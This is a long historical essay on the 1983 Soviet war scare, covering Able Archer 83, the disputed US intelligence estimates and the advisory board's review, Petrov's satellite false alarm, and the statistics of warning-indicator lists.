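Gordievsky's reports from the KGB's London station showed British intelligence what KGB headquarters was asking its officers, information the Americans lacked. By March 1984 the British had told Washington of what he saw as Soviet paranoia about an American first strike. The National Security Agency had reported the air alert in East Germany on 4 November, so the Americans already knew what some of the aircraft there were doing. General Perroots later wrote that Gordievsky knew nothing of a military alert. The National Security Archive is therefore only half right to credit the British with being the first to report the Soviet response to Able Archer.

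The report was poorly received in Washington, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The British ambassador raised it with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, but he was unclear about the events, and his aide who knew most about them was abroad. An officer from the department's intelligence bureau then gave Eagleburger a sceptical account, which he later said was meant to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected the Foreign Office of using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles. Some officials in Britain's defence ministry were also sceptical.

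A few people in Washington wanted the evidence re-examined. On 29 March, Meyer (1984), in *Memorandum From the Vice Chairman of the National Intelligence Council (Meyer)*, passed on a general's proposal that the National Security Agency review what it knew. He asked whether the Soviet response was what one would expect from a country that really anticipated a first strike. Nobody seems to have answered that question properly before the agencies issued their joint assessment in May.

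### The estimate of May 1984

The American intelligence agencies gave their joint judgement in a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a format used for urgent questions, dated 18 May 1984. Its main author was Fritz Ermarth, the CIA's national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union. He and his colleagues believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States".

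Western analysts had to explain other Soviet actions besides the reaction to Able Archer. Since November 1983 the Soviet navy had held a major exercise in the Norwegian Sea and sent out large numbers of missile submarines. Soviet forces had also fired SS-20 missiles at an unprecedented rate and prepared air operations in Afghanistan, while Soviet officials had tried to change the rules for Western flights to Berlin. The analysts thought each action was sufficiently explained by its own military or political purpose. They called the reaction to Able Archer a "counterexercise", though "somewhat greater than usual".

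The analysts relied mainly on the absence of a combat alert across all Soviet forces and of fear or belligerence in Moscow's private diplomatic messages. They argued that Moscow's decision to limit the alert to selected air units showed it did not think a NATO attack was possible at the time. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) uses the same argument against treating the alert as proof that war was close.

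The point about the air units has some force, since a government that expected nuclear war within days would probably have readied much more than its fighter-bombers in two countries. But the board found a serious flaw in the analysts' evidence that the other units were quiet. Where they had no information about a unit's readiness, they had apparently assumed it had not changed. They had also never specified what defensive steps they would expect a frightened Soviet Union to take. Some intelligence officials later told the board that the Soviets might have been trying to get ready without raising tensions, which would also have produced a small, quiet alert.

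The diplomatic evidence has held up better. The National Security Archive objects that Andropov had warned Averell Harriman of a dangerous "red line", but that conversation took place in June 1983, before the six months the estimate covered. The Archive's other examples are more damaging. Two sources told a White House official that people in Moscow were obsessed with war, although these were not formal messages between governments.

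Ermarth's team conceded that they knew too little about the Soviet leaders' mindset and had not been able to study in detail how Moscow might have assessed NATO's recent exercises. Deep in the text, they called it "conceivable" that the war talk reflected real worry about an attack in the near future. These admissions are hard to reconcile with the word "strongly" in their main judgement. Later Soviet testimony suggests that the judgement was probably right, but the analysts did not have the evidence to be so sure of it.

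The State Department then prepared a version for NATO allies and removed every reference to Able Archer and the Soviet reaction. The head of its intelligence bureau noted in his covering memo that British concerns had prompted the review.

### Casey's memorandum

On 19 June 1984 William Casey, the CIA director, sent Reagan and his senior advisers a different view. His warning staff had looked at a longer period than the estimate covered and compiled what he called "a rather stunning array of indicators". The Soviet Union had delayed troop rotations, extended military service, called up more reservists and converted tractor plants to make tanks. It had also stopped lending army trucks for the harvest, a step it had last taken before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

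Casey reasoned that bluster should require little sacrifice, but these measures left resources exposed and made consumers and soldiers unhappy. He thought this gave "a dimension of genuineness" to the Soviet expressions of concern. This is a good argument that the Soviets were not only talking, but it does not show what they were worried about. A government that expected ten years of rivalry with a stronger opponent might also build more tanks and keep its army trucks.

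Casey also introduced the list as evidence of "increasing aggressiveness", so a reader could easily take it as a sign that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, responded by asking for an estimate of the challenges Moscow might pose over the next six months. When the memorandum leaked a month later, the *Washington Times* reported that Russia was at a "high level of battle readiness".

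Casey's colleagues objected quickly. The day after he sent the memorandum, Ermarth and another official drafted talking points for him to use with other members of the government, including a statement that he had not meant to suggest any immediate danger. At the State Department, Kelly and Montgomery told the secretary of state in *CIA Study of Indicators of Increased Soviet Aggressiveness* that they had "serious reservations" about the memorandum's tone and method. They called it a "shotgun listing" of reports. The complaint was reasonable, because a long list of unusual acts is alarming even if the acts are unrelated.

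A second estimate, in August, repeated the first's verdict in nearly the same words. It acknowledged extraordinary Soviet activity over the past six months but judged that this fitted plans that had been developing for years. It expressed confidence that American intelligence would detect the preparations for a major war. It also said that American warning methods were designed to give one or two months' notice and were less reliable over longer periods. The intelligence officer responsible for warning thought the draft too categorical but had no procedural way to put his dissent into the estimate, so he sent its drafter a memo.

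### New evidence, and a general's letter

Over the next four years the agencies repeatedly changed their minds. In July 1985, analysts studying Soviet deception strongly doubted that Moscow had meant its secret intelligence orders to reach the West. This weakened the propaganda theory, which did not easily account for the KGB secretly telling its own officers to look for an attack. Gordievsky escaped from Moscow that summer, and a fuller report from him, with KGB documents, circulated in Washington in October.

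In December 1987 another estimate returned to the sceptical view that top Soviet leaders had not seen a surprise attack as a serious prospect. A 1988 estimate accepted that RYAN had come from "high-level political concern", but only in an annex that very few people could read. A more widely distributed estimate that December still repeated the old doubts.

In his letter of January 1989, Perroots complained that the agencies had never properly dealt with the Soviet alert. He had not known its extent when he advised against raising American readiness. Officials kept telling him that if the alert had been real, they would have detected more signs of it. In the text printed in the *Editorial Note*, he said this might be "whistling through the graveyard", because they might not have looked hard enough. He asked what might have happened if American forces had started to prepare as a precaution.

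Later accounts often leave out his caution. He called the situation "potentially disastrous" but wrote that it was uncertain how close to war the two sides had come, "or even if that was a possibility at all". He also reported Gordievsky's suspicion that RYAN might have been some kind of internal political ploy.

Ermarth, who by then chaired the National Intelligence Council, forwarded a reply that two officials had written. They agreed that the alert was worrying and that commanders in Europe needed better information, but said the letter contained nothing that would change the agencies' strategic judgements. Ermarth added his personal view that "the failing here was not grave", though he was not a disinterested judge, having written the estimate himself. The two officials also treated the conclusions of 1984 and 1988 as broadly the same. This puzzled the board, because the earlier analysts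 had dismissed the scare and the later ones had largely accepted it.

### What the board concluded

The board spent about a year reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. In February 1990 it reported that there was "little doubt" Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets. It thought the agencies had given Reagan assessments that understated the risk. It also thought American actions in 1983 may have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger".

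The board qualified these findings more than their reputation suggests. It called its account a plausible interpretation of a large but incomplete body of evidence and said that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. It acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale Warsaw Pact preparations, and suggested that the mixed Soviet response might reflect uncertainty in Moscow. When Jones and colleagues published the report in 2015, they said it showed the war scare "was real". The board had come close to saying that, but it had not established that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week. The board was also sometimes imprecise, as when it referred to an "imminent" American attack that the Soviets had expected for more than two years.

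The board mainly criticized the 1984 analysts' method. It thought they should have set out the competing explanations in full and given each two weights, one for its likelihood and one for the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. It suggested three explanations: propaganda, a power struggle in which Kremlin factions found it useful to exaggerate the American threat, and genuine fear of a first strike.

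A calculation with invented numbers shows why the second weight matters. Suppose analysts put the probability of genuine fear at only 10 per cent, and that dismissing genuine fear would do 100 units of harm while believing feigned fear would do 1.

Expected harm of dismissing the fear = 0.1 × 100 = 10

Expected harm of believing it = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The government should then act as though the fear might be real, even though it probably is not. But this depends on what acting on the fear would involve. Perroots had suggested moving the annual exercise away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November, which would have required almost no sacrifice. Delaying the missiles would have required a much larger one and might have taught Moscow that professing fear brought concessions. If that raised the harm of believing a false fear to 20 units, the expected harm would be 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the government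 would do better to dismiss the fear. The board's method therefore supports small reassurances much more clearly than changes of policy.

Ermarth has continued to defend the estimate. He told The Week that hindsight makes it easy to second-guess the CIA, and that it is a great exaggeration to say the world moved closer to war. He has a point about hindsight, since the board conceded that some of its confidence came from information nobody had in 1984. But the board's complaint about overconfidence does not depend on later information, because Ermarth and his colleagues had themselves described the gaps in their knowledge.

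Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis during the scare, came to see the agency's dismissal of Soviet fears as a major intelligence failure. "I don't think the Soviets were crying wolf," he wrote in a passage quoted by the National Security Archive. He thought they might not have believed an attack was imminent in November 1983, but they seemed to find the situation very dangerous. His view differs less from the 1984 estimate than it seems to, because Ermarth's team had denied only that Soviet leaders saw imminent danger.

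Fischer, writing as a CIA historian in 1997, agreed with the board on the general question and titled his conclusion "The War Scare Was for Real". His work also reveals a weakness in the board's report, which did not systematically compare American military activity with the Soviet responses to it, although the board thought such a comparison would be very useful. American probes of Soviet borders were central to Fischer's account. If he is right about their effect, some of the Soviet behaviour that the board found anomalous was a reaction to them.

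### One list, three readings

The main dispute has been among three explanations: propaganda against the missiles, ordinary counter-signalling (a show of readiness in answer to NATO's exercise) and fear. Each explanation can account for most of the items on the list.

| What analysts learned | Propaganda | Counter-signalling | Fear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public talk of war | An attempt to stop the missiles and divide NATO | A warning to go with the display of readiness | Leaders said what they believed |
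| Secret orders to KGB stations | Useful only if Moscow expected a leak | Routine checks on a large exercise | Leaders wanted to know whether an attack was coming |
| Armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland | Support for the talk, if the West noticed | The usual response on a larger scale | A precaution against an attack disguised as an exercise |
| No sign of a general alert | Leaders knew they were safe | A limited exercise needed only a limited response | Leaders were unsure, or afraid of provoking NATO |
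| Army trucks kept from the 1984 harvest | An expensive way to support a bluff | Part of a long programme to improve readiness | Leaders wanted the army ready all year |

Secrecy is the best evidence for choosing among these explanations. A government that wants to impress or frighten an opponent must let the opponent see its actions, but according to the board, the Soviets ordered many of these steps in secret so that the Americans would not detect them. This is strong evidence against propaganda as an explanation of the military measures, though not of the speeches. It is weaker evidence against counter-signalling, because Soviet commanders may have assumed that the Americans were listening anyway. Secrecy fits precaution best, but a commander can take precautions against something he thinks very unlikely.

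The 1984 analysts called the Soviet reaction somewhat greater than usual, while the board called it "unparalleled in scale". Neither judgement means much without a detailed record of what Soviet units had done during previous Able Archers. Analysts could have written down beforehand what they would expect from a frightened government and from one that was only posturing. The most useful signs of real fear would have been burdensome steps that the West was unlikely to notice, such as leaders moving to bunkers.

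The timing is mild evidence that Soviet fear was real. If the war talk had been meant only to stop the missiles, it should have faded after the first ones arrived in late 1983. But the board found that the KGB pressed its officers harder in early 1984 and began to lose interest around the middle of the year. This evidence is not conclusive, because more missiles were still to come and Moscow also had reason to make Reagan look dangerous before the American election in November.

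The Americans had some relevant evidence but did not put it together. The FBI had noticed that from 1982 Soviet spies were seeking more information about American military plans, and that Czechoslovak intelligence was looking aggressively for signs of war in 1983 and 1984. Neither observation reached the analysts who wrote the estimates. American agencies had also given some double agents material that Moscow could have read as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

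### The dispute over Perroots's letter

The board's report remained secret until October 2015, when a government appeals panel released most of it. The public learned only then that Perroots had written a letter. According to the National Security Archive, the Defense Intelligence Agency told a court that it had lost its copy of the letter. But State Department historians had found another copy in the CIA's files, and they used it to make the 2021 transcript.

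The Archive then sued the CIA for the original. The CIA released a cover letter but withheld the entire text of the memo, and Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in the agency's favour in *National Security Archive v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2022). The federal appeals court in Washington agreed on 7 June 2024. The Justice Department's *Nat'l Sec. Archive v. CIA* (2024) explains that an agency can lose the right to withhold a secret that it has officially acknowledged. The judges held that the State Department's publication did not count as an acknowledgement by the CIA, even though it had made the text public. They relied on classified statements that the CIA had not been involved in the disclosure.

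The State Department cited these rulings when it removed 15 pages from its volume, although the appeals court had not addressed removing published material. The deleted pages also included the reply to Perroots and a note on McFarlane's recollections, neither of which was part of the case. The rulings still allow the CIA to withhold the original, but the National Security Archive posted its own copy of the deleted pages online in November 2025.

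### How much did it change Reagan?

McFarlane told the board that Casey's memorandum surprised Reagan, who called the events it described "really scary". But McFarlane knew that the idea of an American first strike was preposterous, and he found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear one. The board regarded this kind of reasoning as one of the main errors of the period.

Reagan had considered that the Soviets might be afraid before he saw the memorandum. On 14 June 1984, five days before Casey sent it, he wrote in his diary that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he would like to meet the new Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, to find out. The National Security Archive introduces this entry as a conclusion Reagan reached after weighing the "stunning array of indicators", but he could not have drawn it from the memorandum, which Casey had not yet sent.

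In an earlier and more suggestive entry, from 18 November 1983, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention, and that he and the secretary of state had discussed setting up new channels to Moscow. He wrote this a week after Able Archer but did not mention the exercise. No issue of the President's Daily Brief, his regular intelligence summary, had mentioned it either. The report on Soviet nuclear preparations in Poland did not go out until 2 December.

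McFarlane is the main witness on whether Reagan knew more than this, and his accounts conflict. In December 1988 he told a CIA interviewer that he had discussed Soviet anxieties with Reagan several times, but that neither Gordievsky's reports nor the war scare caused the change in policy. He said Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second. He later told the board that he could not remember hearing anything about Able Archer. In 2009 he recalled that the Soviet reaction had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia the week of the exercise. The 1988 account deserves the most weight because it is the earliest, although an adviser might naturally remember a change of course as planned.

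The National Security Archive argues that the November diary entry contradicts McFarlane, who recalled Reagan saying that Soviet paranoia was something "we could not let bother us". The entry does show that Reagan wanted to reassure Moscow. But reassurance could have been part of the turn to diplomacy McFarlane described, and Reagan wrote that he wanted to offer it "without being in any way soft on them".

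In his 1990 memoir, Reagan wrote that he had been surprised to learn, over his first three years in office, that many people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy were genuinely afraid of America. He said he learned this from dealing with Soviet leaders and with other heads of state who knew them. He could not discuss classified reports in the book, so his silence about Able Archer proves little. The scare probably strengthened a belief he was already forming and made him keener to meet a Soviet leader, but there is no good evidence that it turned him from confrontation to diplomacy. The missiles arrived on schedule, and his first summit with a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not take place until November 1985.

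The effect on officials below him was modest but easier to see. The CIA began producing regular reports on strategic warning. By the spring of 1984, some officials thought it wise to notify the Soviet Union before future nuclear exercises. Colin Powell, then military assistant to the defence secretary, wrote that an exercise called Night Train 84 could show strength of purpose, but that others could also see it as a sign of intent to use nuclear weapons.

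## What kept false alarms from turning into action?

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, Soviet officers received a satellite warning that the United States had launched missiles. This was much more direct than anything on RYAN's lists. Neither that alarm nor the Soviet air alert in November led to an attack, partly because of how the Soviet Union had organised its nuclear forces and partly because of what one officer decided or happened not to know.

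### The satellite alarm

The satellites were part of Oko, a system designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles leaving American silos. The Soviet military had accepted it for service only in December 1982. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer that night at Oko's command centre, Serpukhov-15, near Moscow. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he remembered a siren and a large red screen showing the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth. The message on the screen changed to "missile strike".

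The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But operators could also look at the picture from the satellites' sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) gives three other reasons Petrov thought the alarm was false. He considered a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year. He expected a real American attack to involve many more missiles. He also knew the system was new and had raised false alarms before.

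Petrov told the BBC that he also doubted the alert because it looked too good. A target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those conditions. But he said he was never sure and put the odds at 50-50. He telephoned headquarters, reported a malfunction and waited. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right.

Accounts differ on whether Petrov reported the alarm to his superiors. The BBC writes that he decided not to, against his instructions, but the same article describes his call about a malfunction. Podvig's version makes more sense. The computer apparently sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, as far as the General Staff, so Petrov could not have kept it to himself. He added his own assessment that it was false. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, his later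 account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information.

Petrov's superiors accepted his assessment and then investigated. A high-level commission reporting to the defence minister reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Petrov recalled that a general first praised him and promised him a reward. Instead he got a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat. He kept quiet about the incident for ten years because he thought the failure was shameful for the army.

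### What Petrov could not decide

Petrov had no power to launch anything. Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, describes three command centres above his, belonging to the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If the General Staff had judged the attack real, its duty officer would have had to arrange a call among the country's leaders, which probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then have sent a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible for a launch order to reach the missiles. In normal peacetime conditions, the missile forces could not have carried out a launch order.

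Even after the preliminary command, the General Staff would have waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only then could the leaders have ordered retaliation, and they could still have decided against it. The BBC's statement that a retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain" seems wrong. It depends on the Soviet Union having planned to launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands. A Soviet commission had considered that policy in the late 1960s, and the government rejected it. Soviet radars would have detected incoming missiles too late to leave much time for a decision, and planners expected enough of their own missiles to survive an attack.

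Soviet engineers deliberately designed the command system to guard against unauthorised launches. They wanted the probability of one to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In the 1980s officials discussed a system that would launch automatically if the leaders were dead and warheads were falling, but the idea did not win enough support, and Podvig writes that the system never ran in that mode.

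Podvig's account is less alarming than that of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which imagined Soviet leaders with at most ten minutes to confer and issue commands. Both could be right, because the leaders did not have to fire within ten minutes but might have had to send the preliminary command before a decapitation strike killed them. Podvig thinks the threshold for sending that command was not very high, since it was not a launch order. He works mainly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because hardly any documents about Soviet nuclear accidents are public. Leaders in a panic might have ignored the procedure.

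Earlier alarms suggest that the system could at least survive mistakes. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, while showing it to a visiting party official, ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. One obeyed, but the others recognised the mistake and ignored the standard procedure.

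That second case is only partly reassuring. About twenty-nine groups of officers judged correctly, but only by not following an order. Officers were used to faulty equipment, which made them slow to believe an alarm. This habit was useful in peacetime, but nobody had designed it as a safeguard, and better equipment might have weakened it.

### Did one man prevent a war?

The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* takes the popular view that Petrov's decision prevented a mistaken retaliatory strike. Petrov did not call himself a hero, but he thought it had mattered which officer was on duty. He said that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. The written protocol required a decision based on what the computer showed, so another officer might well have confirmed the attack.

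The General Staff quickly accepted Petrov's word that the alarm was false. Miles argues that officers in constant fear of an attack would have challenged it. Podvig thinks somebody would probably have recognised the alarm as false whatever Petrov said, and he has found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on it.

Miles's inference is reasonable but a little too strong. A commander could have been very afraid of the United States and still have doubted a report of five missiles from a nine-month-old system. The quick dismissal is better evidence that officers distrusted their satellites than that they trusted Reagan. RYAN was also based on the assumption that visible preparations would precede an attack, and nobody had reported any that would explain a sudden launch that night.

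The speed of the dismissal also raises a problem for anyone who takes comfort in the number of command levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four command centres had a 10 per cent chance of believing a false alarm. If each checked the evidence for itself, the chance that all four would be fooled was:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

But if the upper three accepted whatever Petrov's centre told them, the chance was 1 in 10. The real arrangement was somewhere in between. The higher centres received the alarm directly, and the early-warning army also ran radars that would have shown nothing. Still, the General Staff's readiness to take Petrov's word suggests that the man at the bottom strongly influenced those above him.

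Petrov exercised good judgement under pressure, and he could not know that others would have caught a mistake. He probably did not save the world, because the procedure above him left several chances to stop and did not call for a launch before warheads landed. Luck also helped. The faulty warning showed only five missiles, which made little sense as a first strike. If it had shown several hundred, he would have lost one of his best reasons for doubt. The warning also came in September, before Soviet aircraft in East Germany were armed and on 30 minutes' notice.

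### The brake on pre-emption

Waiting for nuclear explosions protects a country from a false alarm only if it plans to retaliate, because a government that wants to strike first cannot wait for them. This was the most important safeguard in September, but it would have been of little use in November if Soviet leaders had come to believe that Able Archer was cover for an attack. The remaining safeguard was the requirement that political leaders authorise any use of nuclear weapons.

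Miles, citing official doctrine and the recollections of former missile officers, writes that a pre-emptive strike had to involve the Politburo. He infers from its quiet agenda that month that nobody was near a decision. The first point is well supported, but the second depends on whether the whole Politburo had to be consulted. Podvig thinks the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone, but he describes a call among a few officials rather than a meeting of the whole Politburo. If so, three frightened officials might have been enough to order a strike without it appearing on the Politburo's agenda.

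In November 1983 one of those men was Andropov, who was in hospital. His illness made a hasty decision harder to arrange, but it also meant that a very sick man, or whoever spoke for him, would have had to weigh the evidence. The design was sound in that no air force commander could legally start a nuclear war, but it could not ensure that the people at the top would judge well.

Storing warheads separately was another safeguard. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union kept its non-strategic nuclear weapons, the kind that the aircraft in East Germany and Poland would have carried, apart from the aircraft and missiles meant to deliver them. A separate branch of the defence ministry guarded the weapons. The advisory board reported that Soviet helicopters carried warheads to combat units during Able Archer. That report is uncertain, but it matters so much partly because, if it is true, commanders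 had already begun to remove this safeguard.

### Perroots's advice

Two officers at Ramstein in West Germany made the decision on the American side. On the morning of 5 November Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, read the report that Soviet fighter-bombers were on heightened alert. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that there was unusual activity in East Germany, probably in reaction to Able Archer. According to Perroots's memo in the *Editorial Note*, Minter asked whether they should raise the readiness of their own forces. Minter had the authority to do this himself. Perroots said they should watch carefully, but there was not enough evidence to justify a real alert.

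Perroots made this judgement on poor information. He did not learn of the nuclear preparations in Poland until December, because the source of that report could not deliver it quickly. He later wrote that if he had known, he was "uncertain what advice I would have given". The delay was lucky, because fuller information might have led to a more dangerous decision.

The advisory board called Perroots's recommendation "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and said that the officers had acted "correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". Nobody had told them that Soviet thinking about an American attack might have changed. (The board described them as the officers in charge of the exercise, which was imprecise because it was a NATO exercise.) The CIA officials who answered Perroots's letter in 1989 saw the same paradox, that he believed he had been right for the wrong reasons. They concluded that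 warning systems could not replace experienced professional judgement.

Perroots's restraint may have kept the situation from getting worse, but the National Security Archive's suggestion that it may also have ended the war scare is hard to support. The KGB pressed its officers harder in the months after the exercise, and no known Soviet document mentions the absence of an American alert.

We can only guess how Soviet observers would have read a matching alert, but some of the relevant facts are on record. Soviet radio intercept units that had been following the autumn exercises had not returned to their bases, so they were well placed to notice a change. American airmen at Ramstein and elsewhere were already pretending to ready combat aircraft in local tests. In a real alert, they would have loaded live weapons on the same airfields, perhaps within hours of these tests. From outside, the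 exercise would have seemed to be becoming real.

KGB headquarters had told its stations months earlier to expect this trick. Perroots also recalled Gordievsky's claim that analysts in Moscow expected NATO to attack from an alert level called State Orange (unrelated to the imaginary enemy of the same name). The aircraft tests were simulating that level. Soviet commanders might have responded by arming more squadrons. American intelligence would have seen this, and each side would then have been reacting to the other's precautions.

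But the spiral could also have stopped early. Soviet officers knew that they had put their own aircraft on alert, and might have recognised an American alert as a reply. They had Rupp's reports from NATO headquarters and were listening to NATO's nuclear-release circuits. No Pershing II was ready to fire. According to the CIA officials' summary, Perroots worried that another officer in his position might recommend a precautionary alert, which could have "serious escalatory consequences". "Could" seems right, since a matching alert would have added a real danger to a week that otherwise had few, but war would still have required several more bad decisions.

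### The leaders who stayed away

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, claimed that he removed one possible source of alarm before the exercise by keeping Reagan and other leaders out of it. Miles, who relies on an October 1989 interview with McFarlane, writes that much of the leadership of the US European Command, including NATO's supreme commander, also did not take part.

The claim is plausible because RYAN's watchers were interested in these people. Reagan spent the second half of the exercise on a public visit to Japan and South Korea. If he had gone to a command post out of public view while NATO practised a nuclear release, that would have matched several of the things the watchers expected to see.

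However, the evidence that anyone changed the list of participants is weak, since neither Weinberger's memory nor Pedlow's account from the NATO files supports the claim. If McFarlane was right, this is the only known case of an official altering Able Archer because of how it would look from Moscow. Otherwise, the leaders' absence was ordinary practice. Either way, there is no sign that the Soviets noticed.

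### Giving notice

After 1983 governments began to tell each other more about their exercises and missile tests. Four agreements matter here.

| Agreement | Main terms | Would it have covered Able Archer 83? | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockholm Document, September 1986 | 35 states promised 42 days' notice of land exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, observers at 17,000 troops, and up to three inspections a year on their territory | No, because too few troops moved. It would have covered the large field exercises that came before | The Vienna Document replaced it in 1990. That is still formally in effect, but Russia has largely stopped applying it since 2022 |
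| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, September 1987 | Washington and Moscow each set up a centre, joined by a direct link, to exchange the notices that other agreements require | No. It created a channel, not a duty to announce exercises | In force |
| Launch notification agreement, May 1988 | Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | No. It concerns launches | In force |
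| Strategic exercise agreement, September 1989 | Each side gives at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers each year | Almost certainly not. The exercise was NATO's, and its B-52s flew only on paper | In force |

The Stockholm Document was a political commitment, not a treaty, and it had a gap that would have mattered in 1983. A government that called an alert without warning its own troops in advance had to notify the other governments only when the activity began. The two later notification agreements are legally binding and have outlasted New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

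Able Archer probably didn't cause these measures, because work on them had already begun. European governments agreed in September 1983, before the exercise, to hold the conference that produced the Stockholm Document. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner were already promoting risk reduction centres. In November 1982, Reagan had publicly proposed advance notice of missile tests and major exercises, saying he wanted to reduce surprise and uncertainty.

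There is better evidence that the scare increased support for an old idea. In 1984 British officials drafted a paper proposing that NATO routinely tell the Soviet Union about exercises that included simulated nuclear operations, and some American officials had similar ideas. In 1990 the advisory board recommended that the United States review how it managed its exercises. But no known document links any of the four agreements to Able Archer, and none of the agreements contains the British proposal.

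Advance notice would also have solved only part of the problem. Soviet and East German intelligence already knew Able Archer's name, its dates and much of its script. To the extent that the Soviets feared Able Archer, they feared that a familiar exercise might be cover for an attack, and an announcement cannot rule that out. The Soviet Union had itself used Warsaw Pact exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Inspection is more useful against such deception, because a visiting officer can see whether the units in the field are doing what their government said they would.

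A notice must also reach the person watching the screen. On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the warning system at a Russian radar site on the Kola Peninsula still appears to have raised an alarm. Podvig thinks this most likely happened because the notice never reached the radar's operators. Norway changed its procedure for sending notices after the incident. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear command terminal during the alarm. Podvig doubts this and cites some evidence that officials only demonstrated the terminal to him afterwards. Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, have compared the launch with the two incidents of 1983 to see how much international tension affects such decisions. Relations were far better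 in 1995, which probably made the alarm easier to dismiss.

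## Why does a checklist of indicators raise false alarms?

An analyst using RYAN's catalogue had to judge hundreds of weak signs, most of them with innocent causes, and could never be sure the danger had passed. Stanislav Petrov had a single, stronger alarm to judge, and he knew within half an hour that it was false. Fear and bad incentives make a list like RYAN's more misleading, but even a calm and honest intelligence service would have trouble with it. Nobody knows how often the KGB's indicators appeared in ordinary weeks, so the arithmetic has to use invented numbers.

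### A long list always finds something

Suppose each of the 292 indicators in the Stasi's 1986 catalogue had a 1 per cent chance of appearing on an ordinary day, independently of the others.

Expected number per day = 292 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9

Chance of at least one = 1 − 0.99^292 ≈ 95 per cent

About three signs of a coming nuclear attack would then appear on an average day of peace, and only about one day in nineteen would have none. Watching only the 226 indicators that the Stasi counted as covered would hardly have helped, since at least one would still appear on 90 per cent of days.

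Sounding the alarm only when many signs appear at once would not eliminate false alarms. With the same numbers, eight or more signs would coincide by chance on three or four days a year. A higher bar would work if a real attack set off most of the list, but it probably would not. Cynthia Grabo (2002) writes in *Anticipating Surprise* that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and that the best intelligence service would see only a fraction of those. Grabo specialised in warnings of war for the US government from 1949 to 1980, and wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook.

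Suppose an attack produced a tenth of the 292 signs and the watchers saw a fifth of those. They would see about six signs on top of the usual three, or nine in total. Chance alone would produce nine or more on about one day a year, so the count just before a nuclear war would be about the same as the highest count in an ordinary year.

The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986), a monthly report for September of that year, gives examples of ordinary signs. RYAN's watchers had to look for unusual activity around blood supplies. That month the United States was buying large amounts of blood in the Netherlands because about 5 per cent of its own reserves had turned out to be infected with hepatitis. French and West German cities also tested their sirens, staff at Heathrow airport practised for wartime, and Canadians rehearsed evacuations near nuclear power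 stations. The KGB's analysts gave the reason for the blood purchases and did not conclude that an attack was near. But somebody had to find that reason, and a service with three new signs a day will not always find the explanation in time.

Lists also tend to grow. American analysts, Grabo explains, would break a heading such as "mobilization of manpower" into a dozen or more specific items. She advised them to include even signs they were unlikely to detect, in case they got lucky. People who write these lists risk almost nothing by adding a useless item, but they look negligent if they leave out one that later precedes an attack. According to Wolf, after talks with the KGB in August 1984 the Stasi intended to set priorities and limit the length of its catalogue. By April 1986 it had more than forty additions to propose and wanted to issue a supplement every year.

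### Rare events and shared causes

Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms when the feared event is rare. The base rate is how often the event happens at all, before anyone sees an indicator. The likelihood ratio is how much more often an indicator appears when the event is coming than when it is not. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities, combines the two:

New odds of attack = old odds × likelihood ratio

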